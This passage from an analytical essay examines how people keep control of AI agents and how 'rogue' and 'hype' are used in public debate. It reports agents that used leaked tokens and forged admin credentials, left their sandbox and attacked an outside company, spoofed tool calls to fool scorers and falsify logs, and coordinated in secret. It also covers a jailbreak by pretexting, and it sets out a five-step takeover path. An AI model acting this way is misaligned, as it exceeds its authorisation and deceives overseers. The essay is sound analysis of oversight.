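Human checking can also become the slowest part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review by people has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a part that takes a fraction p of the original time becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

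1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose human review takes 20% of the time and AI speeds up everything else. Making the other work ten times faster makes the whole process about 3.6 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the process would be only five times faster. To go beyond this, a company has to shorten the review. So as AI improves, a developer may depend on people more visibly and, for the same reason, have a stronger motive to make their checks quicker or less frequent.

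Withholding help does not always stop a stuck agent, because it may get help elsewhere. METR (2026) found that in the Hugging Face case, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated helped each other. In September, another OpenAI agent asked an outside company's chatbot questions.

### The human share of an espionage campaign

Another problem is that the people an AI system depends on may want it to do harm. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out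 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

Claude was deployed with its normal safeguards. The group got past them by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic is the only source for the percentage, which depends on what is counted. Choosing a bank as a target is one decision, while searching its network may take thousands of steps. If the percentage counts steps, people could have made every important decision and still have done only a small share of the work. The figure is stronger evidence that Claude saved the attackers a lot of labour than that it could have run the campaign without them.

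The operation did need people, but those people were the attackers, and their share of the work gave them, not the targets, control over it. Anthropic could interrupt the campaign because it noticed the activity and the group was using a model that Anthropic provided as a service. This was misuse, not AI running amok. Still, whether an AI system's need for people is reassuring depends on who those people are and whether they would want to stop it.

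### Permissions and passwords

Permissions are easier to take back than the other inputs people supply at the start. An account's owner can cancel a password in seconds, without the agent's cooperation. People can also set a permission in advance to cover only one database or to expire after an hour.

Cancelling a permission works as long as the agent has only the access that people gave it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took several steps in AISI's July test that nobody had approved. It used an access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code, after another laboratory's agent had left the token where anyone could find it. It also tried to use account-recovery procedures, looked for ways around limits on requests, and registered accounts with outside network services.

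A case inside OpenAI was harder to reverse. Axios reports that during the July tests, an unreleased model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. A signing key lets a system recognise a credential as genuine, so whoever holds the key can make new credentials after staff cancel the old ones. To remove such an agent's access, staff have to find out that it has the key, then replace the key as well as the passwords.

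The cases show that an agent can rely on human input that nobody agreed to supply. A person who left a token exposed may not know that an agent is using it, and the agent's operator may be unable to cancel it. Both models were tested with reduced safeguards, so the cases do not show how often deployed agents look for other people's passwords.

### Computers, power and upkeep

A model cannot run without computers, and the largest models need specialised chips in data centres that people power, cool and repair. Computing power is the most useful input for control because people provide it continuously. If they cut it off, the model stops, regardless of its goals or the passwords it has collected.

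The Hugging Face case shows the advantage, because the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that, as a last resort, somebody could have found those machines and unplugged them, though there were quicker ways to stop the agents. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Its training work fell sharply while teams adapted, so OpenAI had to be willing to accept that disruption.

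Giving one model less computing power does not necessarily reduce the total amount of AI work. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its then-unreleased model Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

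Many AI systems cannot be shut down from a single place. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the difficulty. Large models run in data centres around the world, and a developer may not control all of them. Engineers design these data centres to keep a service running when one part fails, which also makes it harder to shut the service down on purpose. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Every copy still needs electricity that people supply, but no one person or company can turn off all the copies.

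People may also hesitate to take away an AI system's computers because they depend on the system. If a hospital has stopped training nurses to rank patients without its chatbot, switching the chatbot off during a busy night endangers patients. Keeping a way to return to manual operation, as CISA and its partners advise, therefore affects people's control over the system as well as their convenience.

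A model could also keep its owner from shutting it down by copying its weights to other computers. In AISI's tests of the skills this would require, models' success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The incidents of 2026 have not overturned that judgement. OpenAI's agents did not copy themselves in July, but this is only weak evidence that they could not have, because their test gave them little reason to try.

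A copied model would still need chips and power, and the owner of the new machines could switch it off. The model would therefore still depend on people, but the means of controlling it would shift from a developer that is watching its models to an owner who might not know it is there.

### An alert in September

On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training worked on an information-search task in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The sandbox did have access to a DNS resolver, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent discovered it could send queries to a public chatbot through the resolver. Hindustan Times reports that it sent at least 20, including one asking for the capital of France. OpenAI owned the machines,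 and its staff knew of the problem within minutes.

The questions may have been trivial, but the response was slow:

| Time after the first successful query | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alert |
| 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stop the training run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. About nine-tenths of the total time passed after a person had acknowledged the alert. The information arrived promptly and the delay was in acting on it, so OpenAI did not have what Wiener called ataxia this time.

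The incident partly supports the reply that people can intervene. OpenAI noticed within minutes, whereas in July it had taken days, and people stopped the run. But OpenAI had announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring only a month earlier, and Kahn notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access it had reported since then. The company said the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It paused the training of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

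The agent was a model in training, so the case provides little evidence of how a deployed product would behave. It provides more evidence about the people and equipment around the model. OpenAI had recently experienced a serious incident, owned the computers and had staff on duty. A small firm that connects a coding agent to its database is unlikely to be better prepared.

### How quickly people would have to act

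People can prevent a particular harm if

n + d + s < h

where n is the time until someone notices the problem, d the time to decide what to do, s the time to carry out the stop, and h the time until the harm occurs. In September n + d + s came to about 160 minutes. That would be quick enough to save Wiener's bottle factory, where the harm builds up over months. It would be far too slow for the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

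Shortening one of the three delays can save no more time than that delay took. If OpenAI's monitoring had raised the alert immediately on 20 September, the run would have ended 12 minutes sooner, after about two and a half hours. If the automatic stop had worked as soon as the alert came, the run would have lasted about 12 minutes.

When h is a matter of seconds, no person can meet the condition, and only limits that people have set in advance will help. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that it needed safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". People still have to supply such safeguards, as they do training, and the designers must foresee what kinds of action to block. OpenAI's staff had not managed to do so in July.

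Another approach is to make the system stop unless somebody acts. Some trains have a handle that the driver must keep pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. An operator could require a person to renew an agent's run every 30 minutes. Under this rule, as long as the timer worked, the person in charge could have ended the run on 20 September within half an hour of the alert by not renewing it, without having to find out how to stop it.

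One drawback is interruption, since an agent working overnight would need someone awake to renew its run. People who renew a run many times a day may also do it without checking it, as supervisors do with approval requests that have always been correct. The method is probably better suited to rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting stored data, than to every step of a long task.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Deleted records stay deleted unless there is a backup, and a malicious package stays online until someone removes it. In the cascade model, switching off the agent prevents new first failures but doesn't stop earlier ones from causing more. The time limit h therefore has to end at the first step that people cannot reverse, which may come long before anyone sees damage.

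### Who should hold the switch

American politicians have responded by proposing an AI "kill switch", including in two bills in Congress that Stan describes. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies control the switch, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials on 18 September to pursue a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

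The two bills differ mainly on who has authority. That matters if a company refuses to stop a system, or if it gains from the system while others bear the risk. A government order would do little in a failure that lasts minutes, because officials would first have to learn of the failure and decide what to do, which lengthens both n and d. A company can act sooner, but it has more to lose by stopping.

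On 20 September, OpenAI could have stopped its own training run at any time, but the automatic stop that was supposed to do so did not work as intended. California's requirement for regular checks comes closest to addressing this fault. Such a check would have to start with a realistic alert during a real run and measure how long the run takes to end, because testing the alert and the off switch separately could miss a broken connection between them.

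## How the public debate uses the words "rogue" and "hype"

When Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, he said it addressed an AI model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". He was referring to the attack on Hugging Face, according to the extract in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Newspapers also used the word "rogue". Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, quotes the headline "Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says it is 'a wake-up call'", along with others such as "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation."

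Others distrusted the story. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported that some people wanted more details and others were criticising the company. The title contains two opposite suspicions, because underplaying an accident hides a company's negligence, while overstating it advertises the power of its product.

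### Three claims that "hype" runs together

People who describe the fear of AI as "hype" may mean that AI systems can do less than the public believes, that they are less dangerous than the public believes, or that talk of danger helps companies sell them. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The capability is overstated | What the systems can do, and how reliably |
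| The danger is overstated | What the systems can reach, what they tend to try, and whether people can stop them in time |
| Talk of danger serves the seller | What companies gain from it in sales, investment or favourable laws |

AI can be dangerous even when its capabilities are overstated. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, an American policy research nonprofit, argues that the AI industry's present course would take power and security away from much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, gave a more specific example in April 2026, in which the danger comes from the models' inaccuracy. After NBC News reported that the US military was using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran, she called the talk of speed a cover for indiscriminate targeting, considering "how inaccurate these models are",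 according to the AI Now Institute.

In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviews Kaplan, an entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer who has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. Yet Kaplan calls the risk that AI will wipe out humanity "made-up" and compares it to the risk that aliens will land tomorrow. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the 2026 incidents give some evidence of how AI agents behave outside their authorised scope, and nobody has similar evidence about aliens. Even if Kaplan is right about extinction, a hospital could still have good reason to worry about its chatbot.

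Finally, warnings of danger can be true even when they benefit the seller. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits from news of burglaries, but the burglaries still happen. A seller's motive does affect how much its warning should change someone's mind, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker issues a warning.

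- If the maker would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 69%.
- If the maker profits from alarm and would also warn about 60% of safe models, it rises only to about 27%.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A company's motive to exaggerate makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but the warning isn't evidence of safety unless the company is more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous ones. The company's motive also doesn't affect evidence from anyone else.

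Marketplace's *Inside the mindset of AI safety workers* (October 2026) observed that recent warnings about out-of-control AI had come mostly from the people making it. It named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jacob Coxon, an employee who had publicly quit the company. A chief executive may win customers or influence by describing a powerful product, while an employee who resigns gives up a job. Coxon's warning is therefore harder to explain as salesmanship, though it could still be mistaken.

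Scholars sometimes use "hype" more broadly. A definition published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) covers promotion, exaggerated claims and "collective frenzy", along with their influence on markets, politics and the media. Under this definition, an accurate warning can be part of hype.

### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a seller's claims at face value. Suppose a company says its advertising software can change how people vote. A critic who warns that the software will destroy democracy, without checking whether it works, has repeated the company's claim and may have helped it find customers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a page for a podcast about Vinsel's idea, applies the term to warnings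 that an artificial general intelligence will fire all the nuclear weapons.

Vinsel later extended the complaint to critics' choice of subjects. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he wrote in 2024 that researchers who denounce technology's harms often go on to study whatever is new and hyped, even if few people use it and it has not yet hurt anyone. General-purpose AI fits that description less well than it once did, because many firms use it and its accidents have harmed people who never chose to use it.

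Criti-hype is a fault in how a critic came to believe something, and the belief may still be true. Readers can check for criti-hype by asking whether any of the evidence comes from someone other than the seller. Some of the evidence about the July attack does, since Hugging Face described the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, and outside investigators later read transcripts of what the agents did. But Vinsel's objection applies to someone who, with no other evidence, repeats a company's claim that its unreleased model is too powerful to sell.

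### Earlier rounds of the dispute

In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) describes the reaction of Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich welcomed the money but considered basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks bigger risks than machines that "run amok". He thought self-aware machines that try to exterminate people were more science fiction than fact. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," he said, and he wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors.

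Much of this has held up well. The coding agent at PocketOS made the kind of mistake Dietterich described, and in the 2025 espionage campaign people used AI to attack computers, as he had expected. He had contrasted ordinary failures with machines running amok, but the attack on Hugging Face was in some ways both. It was a cyberattack, but no person with malicious intent ordered it, and the agents did not need self-awareness or hostility to humanity to carry it out.

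The argument reached a much larger public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter included the question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cites a Reuters report in which critics accused the signatories of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of immediate problems, such as racist or sexist bias in AI systems. The magazine notes that the letter also discussed disinformation and the automation of jobs.

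The essay traces both panic and hype to some of the same people. Musk, who signed the letter, had a record of making grand promises about technology. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had also promoted fears of an AI apocalypse. The essay allows that both men might have believed their warnings, though a cynic might say the warnings kept their names in the press. It adds that these ideas began in a small online community, which is a reason to be sceptical of them but does not make them wrong.

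In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a short statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, summarise a common objection that such warnings divert attention from harms people can already demonstrate and suit the interests of technology companies. Even if both claims are true, they do not establish how large the risk is.

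The journal *Nature* took up the objection in an editorial that June, telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, quoted in the philosopher Huw Price's reply *Big bang, low bar*, contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks". That wording assumes that a future catastrophe is not an actual risk. But every risk concerns something that may not happen, so a future catastrophe is an actual risk if it is likely enough to matter, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was.

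In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offered an alternative to both the promises and the panic about AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society greatly because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, particularly where mistakes could do serious harm. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, and they expect people to be able to keep control of it. By "normal" they mean that society can manage AI much as it has managed other technologies, whereas Perrow used the word for accidents he thought nobody could prevent.

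Their view does not imply that AI is weak or harmless, since electricity is neither. The remedies for the 2026 incidents were mostly ordinary precautions, such as closing network connections, which fits this view. The agents' behaviour fits it less well because, unlike faulty wiring, they searched for gaps in the safeguards and told other agents about them.

### Negligence behind the word "rogue"

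Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2021, objects to the word "rogue". In an interview excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she says the attack on Hugging Face shows OpenAI's "lack of responsibility" and its neglect of "very basic engineering practices". She says that calling the models rogue suggests an autonomy or intent they do not have. She thinks the word helps OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility" and present its models as extremely powerful.

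In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she says that experts can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems, like AI companies, have intellectual property to protect. She sees no reason why AI companies could not allow the same.

The evidence for negligence is strong, since staff let the test continue after the June alert. Khlaaf goes further and says that basic practices could have "perfectly prevented" the attack. That is probably true of a sandbox with no outside connection, but less certain for one that fetches software from outside, because the agents got through by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about.

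Eryk Salvaggio makes a more detailed case in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. He thinks "off leash" describes the models better than "rogue" because OpenAI switched off their safeguards. OpenAI also gave them tasks they could not solve, left them a route to the internet and, he says, gave them no way to quit. He uses "system from nowhere" for an account that describes the machine but leaves out the choices of the people who designed and ran it. He exaggerates when he writes that OpenAI did not monitor the test, since its monitoring raised an alert and the failure was in how staff responded.

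Salvaggio also objects to how people count agents. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one model, so "1,200 agents" suggests far more variety than there was. He writes that running a model a thousand times may give a thousand chances to catch a mistake, or may repeat the same mistake a thousand times. He calls the result a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", a critical term that describes a language model as a program that repeats patterns in its training text.

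This is a good reason not to treat the 700 attackers as 700 independent judgements that the attack was acceptable, but it does not make the attack less dangerous. If one model's fault can appear in hundreds of copies at once, a company that runs many copies is at greater risk from it than a company that runs one.

Common Dreams describes the models as essentially just doing their assignment, which is partly right. They were trying to get a high score on a hacking test, as OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI had not approved attacks on other companies. One agent recognised the difference in a log entry that Salvaggio quotes from METR's report. It wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that it should continue. The entry shows that the limit was still in the agent's notes, though it doesn't prove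 an inner motive.

Other critics take the danger seriously but blame the engineering. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He is especially concerned about "spoofed tool calls", in which an agent's record shows one command while a different one runs in the background. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, says that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained spoofed tool calls. Of those they saw, most were small trials meant to fool the automatic scoring program, but people read the same records to find out what happened. Haldar proposes a log that the agent cannot change, kept outside the part of the system where the agent works. He would also have expected ordinary monitoring of network traffic.

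Haldar's advice is sound whether or not the models have bad tendencies. It also shows why the two kinds of explanation are hard to separate, because a log only has to be protected from an agent that may try to falsify it.

### "Civilizations", "conspiracies" and "sacrifices"

In late August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a post about the attack called *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. The Blaze's *Now they're saying the AIs built 'secret civilizations'* (2026) quotes a summary in which he wrote that three "secret AI civilizations" had arisen in succession at OpenAI over three months. He wrote that the third took over part of the company while people there were largely unaware of the "conspiracy". According to Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient*, Patel's post seemed to provoke a stronger reaction than any other article on the incident.

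Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) lists some of Patel's comparisons in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. Patel wrote about the frustration that agents "felt", referred to the end of a run as a form of death, and likened one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon and another to Alexander the Great. Olson replies that there is no evidence the agents had emotions or understood mortality. OpenAI, after its own investigation, had offered a plainer explanation that combined reward hacking, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and unauthorised communication.

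Olson points out that a scientist could describe a viral infection in the same dramatic style, since it also involves complex interactions and coordination. People are less tempted to do so because viruses don't produce language. The comparison is good, but it is no reason to worry less about the danger, because a virus can kill without motives.

Her main concern is that describing AI in human terms distracts from human failures. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," she writes. She even objects to calling AI companies "labs", because they are commercial organisations that hope to raise billions of dollars from shareholders.

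Patel defended his wording in an addendum that Olson quotes. He saw no value in avoiding "the language of intention, motivation and collaboration" where the behaviour is hard to understand without it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon went further and called "agent civilization" an "apt and correct term", because the models had developed technology together and engaged in forms of trade.

Patel is right that some of these words are useful. If agents collaborated, a discovery by one should turn up in the work of others, and researchers can check whether it does. Saying that an agent felt frustrated adds nothing a transcript could confirm beyond the fact that the agent kept failing and changed its approach. One way to judge a human term is to replace it with what the records show and see how much meaning is lost.

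| Word | What the records show | What the word adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Sacrifice" | Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others | Loyalty and an understanding of loss |
| "Conspiracy" | Agents used unapproved message boards and tried to fool the scoring program | A shared plan against people |
| "Civilization" | Agents reused discoveries and notes left by earlier agents | A lasting society |
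| "Rogue" | Agents attacked systems outside their authorised scope | Rebellion against their makers |

The recorded behavior is serious enough without embellishment. The word "conspiracy" is the most misleading, because it suggests that the agents mainly wanted to deceive OpenAI's staff. Cotra reports that they concentrated on the scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. Someone who took the word literally might look for a secret plan and overlook the badly designed test.

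Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Brussels university VUB, argues that OpenAI encouraged this style by reporting the events as though the models were the main actors. In her view, describing the models in human terms keeps people from scrutinising the company's technical blunders and even leads them to admire the company. She attributes the agents' behaviour to a poor system for scoring and detecting their actions, not to malicious intent. She still writes that "the worst accident is still yet to happen".

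### A warning shot, and the charge of denialism

In this debate, a "warning shot" is an accident that reveals a danger but is mild enough to leave time to respond. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that people had often dismissed predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. Some AI security experts had thought only a real accident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would create enough public pressure for governments to act.

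Cotra, speaking for herself and not her employer, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers. She was surprised that so many had worked together, that they were willing to help one another even when it set back their own tasks, and that they had tried to falsify records. Six months earlier, a typical published case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file.

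Compared with those cases, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She described how the rest might happen:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running.
2. They compromise the systems that staff use to detect them.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the operation.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models.
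5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on them, which makes it possible to seize power.

Cotra expected leading agents to be able to take the first step within about six months. Some readers thought she meant that a takeover could happen in that time, and she later added an explanation.

Her comparison with earlier cases is informative, because she had read the transcripts and could say exactly what was new. The 50% figure is much less informative, because nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. It is also easy to mistake for a probability, but being halfway along a path can be compatible with a small chance of reaching the end. For illustration, if each of the five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen only about 3% of the time. Her strongest argument is the narrower one that these agents hardly tried to hide from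 people, so the next group might be harder to detect even if it were no more capable.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written in late July before the detailed reports appeared, complains that many educated people were dismissing AI safety almost entirely. The columnist, who discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, answers three arguments from users of the social network Bluesky.

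One user called the story a marketing pitch. The column replies that OpenAI lost control of its models, that they broke into a partner company, and that the police became involved. It acknowledges a stronger argument, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that any benefit outweighs the risk of a model that nobody can control and that might attack other companies. Hugging Face discovered and announced the break-in first, which is a better answer to the claim that OpenAI staged it. This doesn't answer the stronger argument, because a company can benefit from how it describes a real accident.

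Another user argued that a model has no intent, so people should not describe its actions in human terms. The columnist agrees that such terms can absolve the people who build AI, but says that critics use definitions to avoid the underlying issue. A third user said the models had merely learned from science fiction and hackers' stories. The columnist replies that this would be more reason to worry, since fiction in the training data can become real behaviour.

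These answers are mostly persuasive, though the arguments they address are easy to rebut. Khlaaf and Salvaggio also reject talk of intent, but neither concludes that the attack was harmless. "Denialism", which the column links to climate change denial, would be an unfair label for them because, like "hype", it groups people who deny the danger with people who blame the company for it.

### Whether blame and worry compete

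Blaming a company for a careless test does not settle how worrying its agents are. Suppose two companies run the same test, with the same gap in the sandbox. If one company's agents find the gap, stop and report it, while the other's use it to attack a stranger, the second company's agents are more dangerous even though both companies were equally careless. Anthropic's reruns came close to this comparison, because Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action far more often than two later models in the same exercise.

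Salvaggio's metaphor of a dog let off its leash leads to the same conclusion. People still want to know whether the dog bites, even though its owner is responsible for what it does.

Blame makes one part of the fear less worrying, because if an accident depended on avoidable mistakes, more careful companies can prevent many similar ones. How reassuring this is depends on how many companies will be careful.

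Suppose two companies run identical agents. One leaves a gap in its sandbox and its agents attack an outsider, while the other company's sandbox holds. Describing the agents' tendencies accurately does not excuse the first company, because the second contained agents with the same tendencies. Unforeseeable behaviour could be a partial excuse, but OpenAI is poorly placed to use it, since it was testing hacking skills, had reduced the safeguards and had evidence of unauthorised communication before July. The more capable and persistent a company believes its agents are, the more precautions it should take.

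Platformer similarly says that AI companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them. But Khlaaf and Olson are also right that wording can hide the company's responsibility. "A rogue AI escaped and hacked a company" leaves out OpenAI, while "OpenAI gave its agents an indirect route to the internet, and they used it to attack Hugging Face" includes both OpenAI's decision and what the agents did.

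It is unclear how much the wording changes what people believe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, warns that organisations may exaggerate how independent AI systems are and obscure the human decisions around them. It also says describing AI in human terms may make speculative dangers more vivid, but researchers need more evidence on whether this causes misplaced fear.

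### Whether warnings distract people from present harms

There is better evidence on the 2023 objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

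Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

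Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
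| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted the p-values because testing many hypotheses makes some striking results likely by chance. Only the first row is clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis. The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the hypothesis and barely misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

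The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their capability question. They asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something, which mixes what AI can do with what it will do. For that reason, they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. People in these samples were therefore not preoccupied with catastrophic harms, even after reading about them.

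The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, which may differ from the effects of years of news coverage. They also measured individual concern. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but parliamentary time and research budgets are limited, so spending more on one leaves less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

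*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at public and political attention and finds that the argument that existential risk distracts from immediate harms is "largely unsupported". Attention to immediate harms did not fall as discussion of existential risk increased, and in some cases it grew. This is evidence against a large effect but does not rule out a smaller one, because attention to immediate harms might otherwise have grown faster.

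People who want to raise alarm about AI have their own reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers come from campaign and policy organisations, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people, and such messages don't necessarily describe the largest risk.

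Both this study and the Zurich experiments predate the attack on Hugging Face. They compared distant catastrophes with familiar harms, and the attack fits neither category. It had a real victim and did limited damage, but it involved the kind of behaviour that people who warn of catastrophe had predicted.
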